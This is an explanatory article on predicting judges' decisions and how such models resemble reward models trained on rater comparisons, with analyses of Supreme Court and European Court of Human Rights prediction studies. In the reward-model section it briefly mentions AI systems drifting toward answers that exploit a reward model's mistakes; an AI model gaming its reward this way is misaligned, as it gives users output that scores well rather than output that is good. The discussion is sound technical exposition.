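# What court-outcome prediction models reveal about modelling individual human judges

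## What does it mean to predict a judge, and how does it resemble training an AI on human ratings?

Judgment prediction means using a model to predict a court's decision or a judge's vote. Scholars have used computation to study the votes of US Supreme Court justices since the 1940s and 1950s, and newer work covers employment tribunals, family courts and asylum courts. Companies that train AI systems also try to predict human judgments. They ask people, called raters, to compare pairs of AI outputs, and they train a reward model to predict which output a rater will prefer. They then use the reward model's scores to train the AI system. Judges disagree with one another, as do raters, so people building either kind of model have to decide whether to model the group or the individual.

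The disagreement is easiest to see when many judges decide the same case. In the spring of 1974, fifty federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced the same defendants on paper for *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974). Each judge received up to thirty files on convicted defendants, nearly all of them real files with the names and dates changed, and returned a sentence for each. One file concerned a butcher who had pleaded guilty to possessing counterfeit banknotes, which carried a maximum sentence of fifteen years. He had two earlier arrests but no earlier convictions. One judge gave him eighteen months in prison, and another gave him two years' probation. Of the 48 sentences that Partridge and Eldridge could rank, 23 included prison and 25 did not.

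Suppose someone trains a model on all 48 sentences and gives it only the file. Because the input is identical every time, the model can at most learn the overall split, a 48 percent chance of prison. That figure describes the judges well as a group but may not describe any one of them. This is a pooled model, one trained on all judges' decisions as if the judges were interchangeable. A judge-specific model uses the judge's identity as an input, or trains on one judge's decisions alone, so it could in principle predict a chance of prison near 100 percent for one judge and near zero for another.

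Whether it would succeed depends on something the experiment could not measure. Each judge saw each file once, so nobody knows whether the judge who chose prison would have chosen it again a month later. Nor would it be enough to label some judges harsh and others soft. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges by severity in thirteen of the cases, and 29 of the 50 had an average rank within three places of the middle. Of those 29, 26 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in at least one other. A useful judge-specific model would therefore have to capture how a judge responds to particular facts, which takes far more data than a single severity score. (The sentences had no consequences for anyone, which may have exaggerated the disagreement. Partridge and Eldridge thought any such effect was weak, because experienced judges differed about as much on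 familiar kinds of case.)

### Inputs, outputs and scores

Judgment prediction models differ in their inputs and outputs. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) uses the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument to estimate the probability that each US Supreme Court justice will vote to reverse the lower court, then simulates the votes many times to get a probability for the case. In *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), which covers UK employment tribunals, models use the facts and the claims to predict one of four labels: the claimant wins, loses, partly wins, or "other". Models of criminal cases may predict several things at once, such as the article of law, the charge and the prison term in *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (2023).

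Some researchers dispute whether all of this counts as "prediction". The employment tribunal team kept the word because they had removed explicit statements of the outcome from the input. But *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out that a court usually settles the facts only when it reaches judgment. A model that takes those facts as input may therefore suffer from leakage, meaning it uses information nobody would have when making a real forecast.

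Accuracy, the share of decisions a model gets right, is a misleading score when one outcome is common. In the Supreme Court term that began in October 2024, Stiglitz counts 328 votes to reverse and 173 to affirm, so a person who predicted "reverse" every time would have been right on 65 percent of votes. This is the base-rate guess, and a model's accuracy means little unless it beats it.

Macro-F1 is harder to inflate by always guessing the most common outcome. For each outcome, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are correct, and recall is the share of cases with that outcome that the model identifies. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 averages it over the outcomes with equal weight. A model that always guesses "reverse" gets an F1 of about 0.79 on reversals and zero on affirmances, for a macro-F1 of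 0.40.

Neither score measures how confident the model was. The Brier score does, by averaging the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as one or zero, so lower is better. A 70 percent forecast of reversal scores 0.09 if the justice reverses and 0.49 if the justice affirms. Predicting reversal with certainty every time would have scored 0.35 in that term, the benchmark Stiglitz reports. That benchmark is easy to beat, since someone who gave every vote a 65 percent chance of reversal would have scored about 0.23, again without reading anything.

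Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the votes to which a model gives a 70 percent chance of reversal, about 70 percent should be reversals. To measure calibration, Stiglitz sorts the predictions into ten bands and averages the gap between stated and observed rates. Calibration matters to a lawyer deciding whether to settle, but a well-calibrated forecast can still fail to distinguish between cases. The flat 65 percent forecast is perfectly calibrated for that term, yet it gives every case the same probability. The pooled 48 percent forecast for the butcher similarly fails to distinguish between judges, and its Brier score on those 48 sentences is 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50 percent every time.

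### Does the law decide, or the judge?

The choice between pooled and judge-specific models reflects an old dispute in legal theory. *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism* (Leiter, 2010) defines formalism as the view that the legitimate legal reasons available to a judge justify one and only one outcome. Realists hold that those reasons often leave more than one outcome open, and that something about the judge then determines the decision. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the realists their best-known formula in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He asked his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who doesn't care about morality and only wants to stay out of jail. Such a man needs to know what the courts will do, and for Holmes the law was "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this leaves out everyone who accepts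 legal rules as guides to their own conduct. A judge, for example, gets no help with a hard case from a prediction of their own decision.

Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, turns the dispute into a test, using French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. If formalism is right, a pooled model should do as well as models trained on single judges. If realism is right, the judge-specific models should win on their own judge and do badly on others. Zambrano would have preferred to hand identical files to different judges but writes that recruiting judges for such an experiment has proved impractical. (The 1974 study is a rare case where it was done by the judges' own choice.)

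The test is sensible, but it fits only one kind of realism. Holmes claimed that a judgment about competing social aims lies behind the logical form of a ruling, and that a decision on a contested question can only embody the preference of a particular body at a particular time and place. A whole bench can share such a preference, in which case a pooled model would predict very well even though formalism was false. If judge-specific models predict better, the reason may simply be that judges in different cities receive different cases.

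Experiments can vary the law and the sympathy a case evokes separately. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to professional judges and law students. Versions of the appeal differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o and the students responded to precedent and hardly at all to sympathy. Changing GPT-4o's instructions did not make it behave more like the judges. At least in this one case, a model that only applied the law would have predicted the judges' decisions poorly.

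### How a reward model works

A reward model learns from raters' comparisons of answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice form one data point.

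The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced with one that produces a single number. It gives each answer a score, r. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1, then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a rater picks a over b is 1/1.37, or 73 percent. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same chance, because only the difference between scores has meaning. A score of 2 therefore doesn't mean an answer is good in absolute terms.

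Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked a and 1.31 if the rater picked b. An optimiser changes the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the average penalty. If 73 raters in 100 prefer a, the penalty is lowest when the gap between the scores is about one, so the fitted gap reflects how the vote split. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the result "a learned judge". Statistically, it is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Logistic regression is the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The model is tested much like a court model, for accuracy on comparisons held back from training and for calibration. It can also be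 tested by how an AI system behaves after training on its scores, which has no equivalent in a plain forecast of a court.

In the second stage, the AI system writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The system may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the system's earlier behaviour. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the system maximises the average of r minus τ × KL, where r is the reward model's score, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the system's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalised.

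### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The judge corresponds to the rater, the case to the prompt with its two candidate answers, and the ruling to the rater's choice. An ordinary reward model is a pooled model, while a rater-specific reward model, whose score depends on which rater it is predicting, corresponds to a judge-specific one. The Bradley–Terry formula can also be applied to the butcher's case. If we treat the 48 sentences as choices between probation and prison, the fitted difference in score is the logarithm of 25/23, about 0.08 in favour of probation. The formula would give the same near-tie if the judges had reached this split by tossing coins.

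That number does not show what judges in general want, because it depends on which judges were sampled. Adding a few lenient judges to the 1974 sample would have widened the gap without any change in the law. Similarly, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling raters' comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score depends on whom the developers sampled and how the model combines people who disagree.

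Unlike most raters, judges normally have to give reasons, which affects what a model can learn from their decisions. Stiglitz argues that a healthy legal system needs these reasons because they shape what lower courts and other people do next. A basic comparison dataset holds only the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer. Some datasets add written critiques, but two raters who choose the same answer for opposite reasons usually leave identical records.

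The law also binds judges, and a higher court can reverse their rulings. Raters have guidelines, which constrain them less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their choices as judgments made under instructions and time pressure, often about ambiguous material, and warns that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Appeals don't guarantee that judges are right, but they leave a public record of which rulings another court thought mistaken, which an ordinary set of rater comparisons lacks.

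Most courts publish who decided a case, so researchers can usually build a judge-specific model. France is a partial exception, where it is a crime to reuse judges' names to analyse or predict their behaviour. Zambrano replaced each name with a dictionary word before linking it to any outcome. In contrast, the basic comparison record used to train an AI on human ratings has no field for the rater. If developers did not keep a record of who made each comparison, they cannot fit a rater-specific reward model afterwards, however much the raters disagreed.

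Predicting a judge differs most from training an AI on human ratings in how the prediction is used. When a model wrongly predicts a Supreme Court justice's vote, the justice still votes, and the error shows within months. In AI training, a reward model's predictions replace the rater's judgments, so the AI system learns from predicted ratings of answers that a rater may never read.

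## How much do trained models add to a simple guess at the US Supreme Court?

The US Supreme Court chooses which appeals to hear, and the justices seldom take a case when they think the lower court ruled correctly, so they reverse most of the rulings they review. In the term that began in October 2024, they reversed 41 of the 56 that Stiglitz counts. Always guessing "reverse" would have been right in 73 percent of those cases, and a model can beat that guess only by identifying rulings the justices will affirm. Knowing which appeal court a case came from would not have helped much. SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025) reports that the justices reversed every ruling they reviewed from four of the federal appeal circuits, but they also reversed ten of thirteen from the Fifth Circuit, so "reverse" was the better guess there too.

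Guessing that the Court will reverse was not always this accurate. *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) reports that over the 35 terms before the study, the Court reversed in 63 percent of cases and 57 percent of justices' votes were to reverse. For most of the Court's earlier history, affirming was more common. A model with 75 percent accuracy may therefore add a lot to the guess in one decade and almost nothing in another.

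### Nine trees and a forest

For the October 2002 term, Theodore Ruger, Pauline Kim, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn set a statistical model against 83 legal experts, 38 of whom had once clerked for a justice. Both sides had to predict each case before oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question the lawyers. Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, describe how the model worked. It consisted of decision trees, each a short series of questions about a case that ends in a prediction. The questions drew on six facts:

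- the circuit the case came from
- the area of law
- the type of party appealing
- the type of party responding
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the appealing party argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

The team fitted the trees to the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. One tree predicted whether a decision would be unanimously liberal, and another whether it would be unanimously conservative. If these two gave no clear answer, nine more trees predicted the justices' individual votes, one tree for each justice. Some of these used the predicted votes of other justices as inputs.

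The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor shows how coarse this was. It first checked whether the lower court had ruled in a liberal direction, and if so, it predicted that she would vote to reverse. When an appeal court upheld a law school's use of race in admissions, a liberal ruling, the tree predicted that she would vote to reverse, but she voted to affirm. The tree made the same prediction in a companion case about undergraduate admissions, which matched the first on all six features, and this time it was right.

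Even so, the model predicted 51 of 68 cases correctly, or 75 percent, while the experts were right in 101 of 171 forecasts, or 59 percent. On individual votes, the model was right 67 percent of the time and the experts 68 percent. Martin and colleagues attribute the model's lead on case outcomes largely to O'Connor, who often held the deciding vote. The experts predicted her votes less accurately than any other justice's. They were most accurate on the justices at the ideological extremes, whose votes less often decided a case.

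The model beat the experts by less than is often remembered. Several experts usually predicted each case, and if the majority prediction in each group is counted, the experts got 40 cases right and 21 wrong, with seven ties, or 66 percent right without the ties. If the ties had split between right and wrong in the usual proportions, the model's remaining lead could easily have been due to chance. The experts also did better than the model on narrow procedural questions. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, a dispute about moving a lawsuit from state to federal court, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous affirmance, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. Martin and colleagues do not compare the model or the experts with the base-rate guess, which would have been right in about 63 percent of cases in an average term of that period, more often than the experts taken individually.

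This kind of model needs a stable bench. Each tree describes one justice, and some trees depend on others, so a single retirement removes one tree and disrupts any that depend on it. The nine justices of 2002 had sat together since 1994, an unusually long time. When Stiglitz reran the method on the 2024 term, the current nine had only two earlier terms together, and the model trained on those terms predicted 70 percent of cases correctly, below the base-rate guess. He got 72 percent by training on every term since 2010 and dropping the links between justices.

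Katz and colleagues designed their model to keep working when the Court's membership changes. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a random part of the data. A single forest covers every justice. It takes the justice's identity as an input, so it is judge-specific in the sense used here, but it also uses measures that apply to any justice, such as past rates of reversing and dissenting and how far these differ from the Court's rates. The forest starts with 125 trees and gains five each term, and the program builds a new forest when a justice joins or leaves. The model trains only on terms before the one it predicts.

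From 1816 to 2015, the random forest correctly predicted 71.9 percent of votes and 70.2 percent of case outcomes. Katz and colleagues compared it with simply guessing the most common outcome of the previous ten terms, which was right for 66.2 percent of votes and 67.5 percent of cases. Using two centuries of data and some 1,500 columns of features, the forest therefore beat the guess by about six percentage points on votes and three on cases. They chose ten terms because that window worked best for the guess in hindsight, so the comparison slightly understates the forest's advantage. The forest also did worse relative to both the ten-term guess and "always reverse" after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005.

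One of the forest's inputs is the time between oral argument and decision. Quick decisions are often unanimous, so the delay helps predict the outcome. Katz and colleagues defend using it because a forecaster can update the prediction as the weeks pass. Stiglitz treats it as a kind of leakage if the aim is to forecast when argument ends, since the delay is not yet known. When he reran the forest on the 2024 term using only what was known at argument, its score fell from 75 to 73 percent of cases, a difference of one case.

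A third team, Aaron Kaufman, Peter Kraft and Maya Sen, reported predicting 74 percent of cases correctly for 2005 to 2015. They used boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, and added features from oral argument. Stiglitz points out that they split the cases into training and test sets at random. The score may therefore be too high, because their model could learn from some cases in a term while predicting others from the same term, which a forecaster cannot do.

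### Predicting a justice from the other eight

Political scientists usually describe justices by ideal points, positions on a line from liberal to conservative that they estimate from votes. The standard set are the Martin–Quinn scores, which cover every justice since the October 1937 term, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Selected Publications*. The underlying model gives each justice a position θ, which may drift from term to term, and gives each case two numbers, a and b:

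P(vote to reverse) = Φ(a + b × θ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, a justice with an ideal point of −2 has a 7 percent chance of voting to reverse, and a justice with an ideal point of +2 has a 99 percent chance. But a and b come from the votes in that case, so nobody knows them before the decision. Forecasting a vote from an ideal point therefore requires estimating from other evidence how the case will divide the Court.

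*Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2011) presents a model that sorts justices and cases into separate blocks instead of placing justices on a single line. The model assumes that a justice's chance of siding with the appealing party depends only on the pair of blocks. It averages over possible sortings, giving more weight to those that fit past votes well. To predict one justice's vote, it uses the Court's record and the other eight votes in the same case. It predicted 83 percent of votes correctly across courts from 1953 to 2004.

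Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's block model predicts a justice's vote from the other eight votes in the case. This isn't forecasting, because the Court releases all nine votes together. They compare the model with the experts of 2002, who got 68 percent, but that is unfair because the experts had to predict before any vote existed. The better benchmark is a rule that copies the majority of the other eight and tosses a coin if they tie. That rule gets 71 percent overall but does much worse than chance in 5–4 cases. When the missing vote is one of the five, the others tie and the coin is right half the time, but when it is one of the four, the rule copies the majority and is always wrong. Its average in these cases is 5/9 × 1/2, or 28 percent, compared with 77 percent for the block model.

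To find out where the gain came from, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo shuffled the votes within each case, which kept the tally but removed any lasting alliances. The block model's accuracy then fell to 71 percent, level with the majority rule. The extra twelve points therefore come from justices who repeatedly vote together on similar kinds of case. A single left–right split does not explain the gain, since the most common group of five made up less than half of the 5–4 majorities. How predictable a justice is also depends partly on what the predictor knows. The experts of 2002 found John Paul Stevens the easiest justice to predict because he was reliably liberal, but he was relatively hard for the block model to predict because, for most of his career, he did not vote consistently with the same colleagues.

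### A language model trained on the briefs

The older models used a few labels for each case. Stiglitz wanted a model that could start from the documents, so he fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model whose parameters Meta has published. This meant continuing its training on votes from the 2010 to 2023 terms. Other language models first reduced the rulings, briefs and transcripts to a structured summary, because a model given too much detail can memorise quirks of the training cases. The summary covered the legal stakes, the procedural history, how often each justice questioned each side, how hostile the questions were and who interrupted whom.

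The model then predicts each justice's vote separately. Combining the nine probabilities into a forecast for the case requires an assumption about how strongly the votes are correlated. Suppose each justice has a 65 percent chance of voting to reverse. The chance of a majority to reverse is about 83 percent if they vote independently, but 65 percent if they always vote together. Stiglitz simulates each case 10,000 times, with a shared random shock that pushes all nine votes in the same direction, and uses earlier data to set the strength of the correlation.

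He tested the model on the 2024 term, which he had kept out of training, and reran the older methods on the same term.

| Method, October 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Trees of Martin and colleagues, adapted | 68% | 72% |
| Forest of Katz and colleagues | 68% | 75% |
| Same forest, only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz, without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
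| Stiglitz, full model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |

The older models barely improve on always guessing "reverse". Stiglitz's full model does better, getting 46 of 56 cases right (82 percent), compared with 41 (73 percent) for the guess. But with so few cases, a 95 percent confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from roughly 70 to 90 percent, which includes the guess's accuracy.

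The model differs from the guess only when it predicts affirmance. The precision and recall that Stiglitz publishes imply nine such predictions, seven right and two wrong, for a net gain of those five cases. A fair coin tossed nine times lands heads at least seven times about 9 percent of the time. The result is encouraging, but one term can't establish that the model beats the guess at predicting case outcomes.

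The votes give firmer evidence. The model got about 373 of 501 right, 45 more than the 328 it would have got by always guessing "reverse". If the votes were independent, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. But votes in the same case are strongly correlated, as we can see from the block model, so 501 votes carry much less information than 501 separate cases would.

Its probabilities also improve on a forecast that never changes. For votes, its Brier score is 0.17, compared with about 0.23 for forecasting 65 percent every time. For cases, the gap is narrower, with a score of 0.16 compared with about 0.20 for forecasting 73 percent every time.

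FantasySCOTUS, the human competitor in the table, is a free online league that the law professor Josh Blackman, one of the three authors of the random forest study, started in 2009. Players predict how each justice will vote. Writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he recalls that the best players got up to 85 percent of cases right, and his own algorithm about 70 percent at its peak. For the 2024 term the crowd got 76 percent of 55 cases, down from 83 percent a year earlier, as he reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). That one-year fall is larger than the model's six-point lead over the crowd. Stiglitz also breaks down 54 of the cases by the size of the majority, and there the model comes out with 44 right and the crowd with 42. (The breakdown may contain an error. It implies that the model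 missed three unanimous decisions, but Stiglitz lists five by name in a footnote.)

The crowd clearly predicts individual votes better than the model does. It has advantages, since players can read commentary and wait until just before the decision, while the model's prediction is fixed when argument ends. The winner's score for the term works out to 484 of 495 votes, or 98 percent. Picking the winner afterwards makes any forecaster look better, but luck alone could not produce that score. Taken at face value, it means votes are much more predictable by the day of the decision than the models' results suggest.

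### Which justices the model helps with

Stiglitz's model was most accurate for Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, at 86 percent each, and least accurate for Samuel Alito, at 67 percent. He takes this as only partial support for the theory that ideology drives votes. Under that theory, the most ideological justices on both sides should be the easiest to predict, but Alito and Clarence Thomas, the two most conservative by Martin–Quinn score, were among the hardest. Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, the justices in the middle, were both easier to predict.

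However, the justices vote to reverse at different rates, so the base-rate guess is better for some than for others. The precision and recall that Stiglitz gives for each justice are enough to calculate how many times each voted to reverse, and therefore what the guess would have scored.

| Justice | Votes | Right by always guessing "reverse" | Right by the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 56 | 38 (68%) | 48 (86%) | 10 |
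| Jackson | 56 | 40 (71%) | 48 (86%) | 8 |
| Gorsuch | 53 | 29 (55%) | 37 (70%) | 8 |
| Alito | 55 | 31 (56%) | 37 (67%) | 6 |
| Thomas | 56 | 33 (59%) | 39 (70%) | 6 |
| Kagan | 56 | 37 (66%) | 40 (71%) | 3 |
| Barrett | 56 | 37 (66%) | 39 (70%) | 2 |
| Roberts | 56 | 41 (73%) | 43 (77%) | 2 |
| Kavanaugh | 57 | 42 (74%) | 42 (74%) | 0 |

By this measure, Kavanaugh looked predictable only because he usually voted to reverse, and the model did no better than the simple guess. For Alito, the model predicted six more votes correctly than the guess did, even though its accuracy for him was low. Five justices, all towards the ends of the ideological range, account for 38 of the 45 extra correct predictions. The experts of 2002 also did best at the extremes, and this pattern fits the ideological theory better than the raw accuracy figures do. But with about 56 votes per justice, a difference of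 two or three votes means little.

Some of the errors suggest that the model gives ideology too much weight. In *Thompson v. United States*, the question was whether a law against false statements also covers statements that are misleading but not false. The model predicted that Alito and Thomas would uphold the conviction, presumably because they seldom side with criminal defendants, but both voted to reverse. Stiglitz attributes their votes to a commitment to the statute's literal text that outweighed their usual sympathies. The Court decides fewer than sixty cases a year, so a model has few chances to learn when that happens.

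### What the justices give away at oral argument

Stiglitz also trained a version of the model without any information from oral argument. Accuracy fell from 74 to 70 percent on votes and from 82 to 71 percent on cases. This version predicted 40 of 56 cases correctly, one fewer than always guessing "reverse", so all of the model's advantage on cases in this term depended on information from oral argument. This version is also the fair one to compare with the 2002 contest, where both sides had to predict before argument. Using a large language model to process the briefs raised this version's vote accuracy above that of the older methods, but by only about two points.

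Including the oral argument raised the model's accuracy by ten points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Neil Gorsuch, but hardly at all for Alito, Thomas, Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett. Without it, the model predicted about 55 percent of Gorsuch's votes correctly, the same as the simple guess. Stiglitz suggests that some justices reveal their leanings when they ask questions, and that some have views too intricate for a summary of the briefs to capture. Both explanations may be right. Roberts had noticed a similar signal in a study of 28 cases, where the side that was asked more questions lost 86 percent of the time.

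A forecast made after oral argument is still a forecast, since the votes aren't yet public. But the model is partly detecting a justice's reaction to the case, which is different from predicting that reaction from knowledge of the justice. A lawyer deciding whether to appeal needs the prediction months earlier.

### Could the outcomes have leaked in?

Stiglitz guarded against leakage by separating training and test cases by term and excluding outside commentary and the date of the decision. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the test term began, so its original training could not have included the outcomes. The weak point is the summaries, which he produced by prompting frontier language models that he does not name. If those models had been trained on text written after the decisions, they could have described the stakes of a case, or the hostility of a question, in a way that hinted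 at the result.

Such hints would make the test score too high only if the summarising models' training data included the outcomes of the 2024 cases. If it included only the outcomes of the 2010 to 2023 cases, Llama would have learned to rely on clues that were missing from the test cases, and its score would have been too low. The version without oral argument is some evidence that hints in the brief summaries did not inflate the score. It used summaries of the same briefs and did no better than the simple guess on case outcomes, though it should have done better if those summaries were full of hints. The descriptions of the questioning could still contain hints, because a model trained on text that gave the outcome might describe a neutral question as hostile. Redoing the summaries with a model trained only on text from before October 2024 would directly test whether hints inflated the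 score.

Live forecasts avoid the problem because no model can have read a decision that doesn't exist yet. Stiglitz has been posting them for the term that began in October 2025. The abstract for his July 2026 conference presentation at Fontainebleau still gave results only for 2024, although the Court had finished hearing the 2025 term's cases. *Predicting the Court* covered every argued case of the 2025 term, using four general-purpose language models without fine-tuning. It found that the usual scores overstated the models' skill, because much of their accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological divisions.

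## How does the answer leak into the input?

Researchers who study the US Supreme Court can work from briefs, lower-court rulings and transcripts that exist before the justices decide. Most courts publish little besides their judgments. To predict such a court, researchers usually take a published judgment, cut out the verdict and ask a model to predict it from the remaining text. The judge wrote that text knowing the result, and the answer can leak into it or into the training data in several ways:

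- A sentence announcing the result may survive the cutting. In *Palau-Martinez v. France*, the European Court of Human Rights writes in its legal reasoning that it has found a violation, before it reaches the formal ruling.
- The judge may have chosen and worded the facts to fit the decision. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, give the example of "respondents failed to", which in a UK employment judgment hints that the employer lost.
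- Researchers may shuffle the years before splitting the cases, as Kaufman, Kraft and Sen did for the Supreme Court, and so train a model on later decisions than some it "predicts".
- Related cases may fall on both sides of the split. The employment judgments that Watson and colleagues collected decide 2.5 claims each on average, and the outcome of one claim is a good clue to the others.
- The writing may reveal which judge is responsible, and the model can then fall back on how often that judge rules each way.

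(Large language models add another risk, since they may have memorised the outcome.)

### The court's own account of the facts

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues ran what they call the first systematic study to predict the court's decisions from text alone (*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, 2016). They used 584 judgments on Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), Article 6 (fair trials) and Article 8 (private and family life). For each article they picked equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would be right half the time.

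Their model used only the frequencies of words and phrases. For each article it took the 2,000 most common phrases of up to four words and grouped phrases that appear in similar contexts into 30 topics. A support vector machine then looked for the weighted sum of these features that best separated violations from non-violations. Aletras and colleagues trained it on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with a different tenth held back. The best version combined the topics with the section of the judgment on the circumstances of the case and got 79 percent right. The circumstances alone gave 76 percent, and the section on the law gave 62 percent.

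Aletras and colleagues removed the formal ruling but kept the Court's legal reasoning. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues objected that this reasoning refers to the outcome, which made the results too optimistic. They are right about the method, but the effect on the headline score was probably small, because the law section, which contains this reasoning, was the worst predictor. It was also missing from 360 of the 584 judgments. Aletras and colleagues explain that the Court omits this section when it declares a complaint inadmissible, which counts as no violation. That can't account for all 360, since only 292 of the cases were non-violations.

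The circumstances section is a more serious problem, because the Court writes that too. Aletras and colleagues accept that its wording may be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome". They argue that the risk is limited because the Court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established, it has to appear impartial, and the parties usually dispute only what the facts mean in law. These are good reasons to doubt that the Court distorts the facts, but an accurate summary can still leak the outcome. If an applicant complained about six events and the Court decided that two of them mattered, a fair summary would dwell on those two.

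This also weakens the conclusion that Aletras and colleagues drew about legal theory. They took the predictive success of the circumstances section as some support for realism, because judges seem to respond to facts more than to legal rules. But if judges select the facts that their legal reasoning requires, the same correlation would appear even if formalism were true.

### Shuffled years

Medvedeva had by then repeated the exercise with Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling at the University of Groningen. They covered nine articles of the Convention and left out the legal reasoning and the judges' names. Their model averaged 75 percent accuracy on shuffled cases, again with equal numbers of violations and non-violations.

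They then trained on judgments up to 2013 for the three articles with the most cases, and tested on later ones. Accuracy was 68 percent for 2014–2015 and 66 percent for 2016–2017. A shuffled sample with the same amount of training data gave 76 percent, so shuffling the years had added eight to ten percentage points. When the training data ended in 2005, accuracy on 2016–2017 judgments fell to 58 percent, although the model also had far fewer cases to learn from.

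Shuffling probably helps because both the law and the caseload change. One of the model's strongest predictors of right-to-life violations was the phrase "Chechen Republic". The Court decided many complaints about killings and disappearances there, and a model trained on some of them can recognise the others. A forecaster could legitimately do the same halfway through such a series but not at the start, yet a shuffled test gives the model credit in both cases.

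Even the 75 percent needs to be compared with a simple guess. Chen (2018), commenting on an early version of the Groningen study in *Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights discussion*, pointed out that about 80 percent of the Court's decisions on these articles were violations. Always guessing "violation" would therefore be right about 80 percent of the time on the real caseload, but only 50 percent of the time on the balanced cases that the team used, so the 80 percent isn't directly comparable with the model's 75 percent. We can roughly estimate how the model would do on the real caseload by supposing that it correctly labels 75 percent of violations and 75 percent of non-violations. Out of 100 cases, 80 of them violations, it would get 60 + 15 = 75 right, five fewer than the guess. It would still be informative, because 15 of the 35 cases it labelled as non-violations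 (43 percent) really would be non-violations, compared with 20 percent of the whole caseload.

### What the judges' surnames can show

The Groningen team also trained a model on only the surnames of the judges on each bench. Its accuracy averaged 65 percent across the nine articles, ranging from 56 percent on freedom of expression to 73 percent on the right to an effective remedy. The team concluded that the judges influence the decision to a large extent.

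That conclusion doesn't follow. A chamber of the Court has seven judges, and one of them is always the judge elected for the accused state. The surnames therefore identify the accused country, and some countries lose far more often than others. They also indicate roughly when the Court decided the case, because judges come and go. Imagine that the Court finds against one state in 80 percent of cases and against another in 20 percent, and that all its judges always agree. With equal numbers of cases from each state, a model given only the national judge's surname would be right 80 percent of the time, even though no judge had made a difference to any outcome.

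The model also had no data on how individual judges voted. Lech Garlicki, the Polish judge, sat on 44 of the benches in the data on the right to an effective remedy, and 38 of them found no violation. The model learned to treat his name as a sign of no violation. But as the team acknowledged, that pattern describes the decisions of the benches he sat on and doesn't show how he voted.

The surnames show that the make-up of a bench carries information about the outcome. Researchers could test whether any of that information comes from the judges themselves by training a second model on only the accused country and the year, then checking whether adding the surnames improves its predictions. Even if it does, some judges may have received different kinds of case from the same country, a possibility that only random assignment would rule out.

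The text may also identify the judge even after the names are deleted. Chen describes work with Elliott Ash in which they converted US judicial opinions into lists of numbers, subtracted the averages for each court, year and topic, and then averaged what was left for each judge. Frank Easterbrook's opinions came closest to those of Richard Posner, who sat on the same court and shared his interest in economics. This suggests that a judge's style or views are recognisable in their opinions, though the comparison doesn't test whether a model could name the author of an unsigned opinion.

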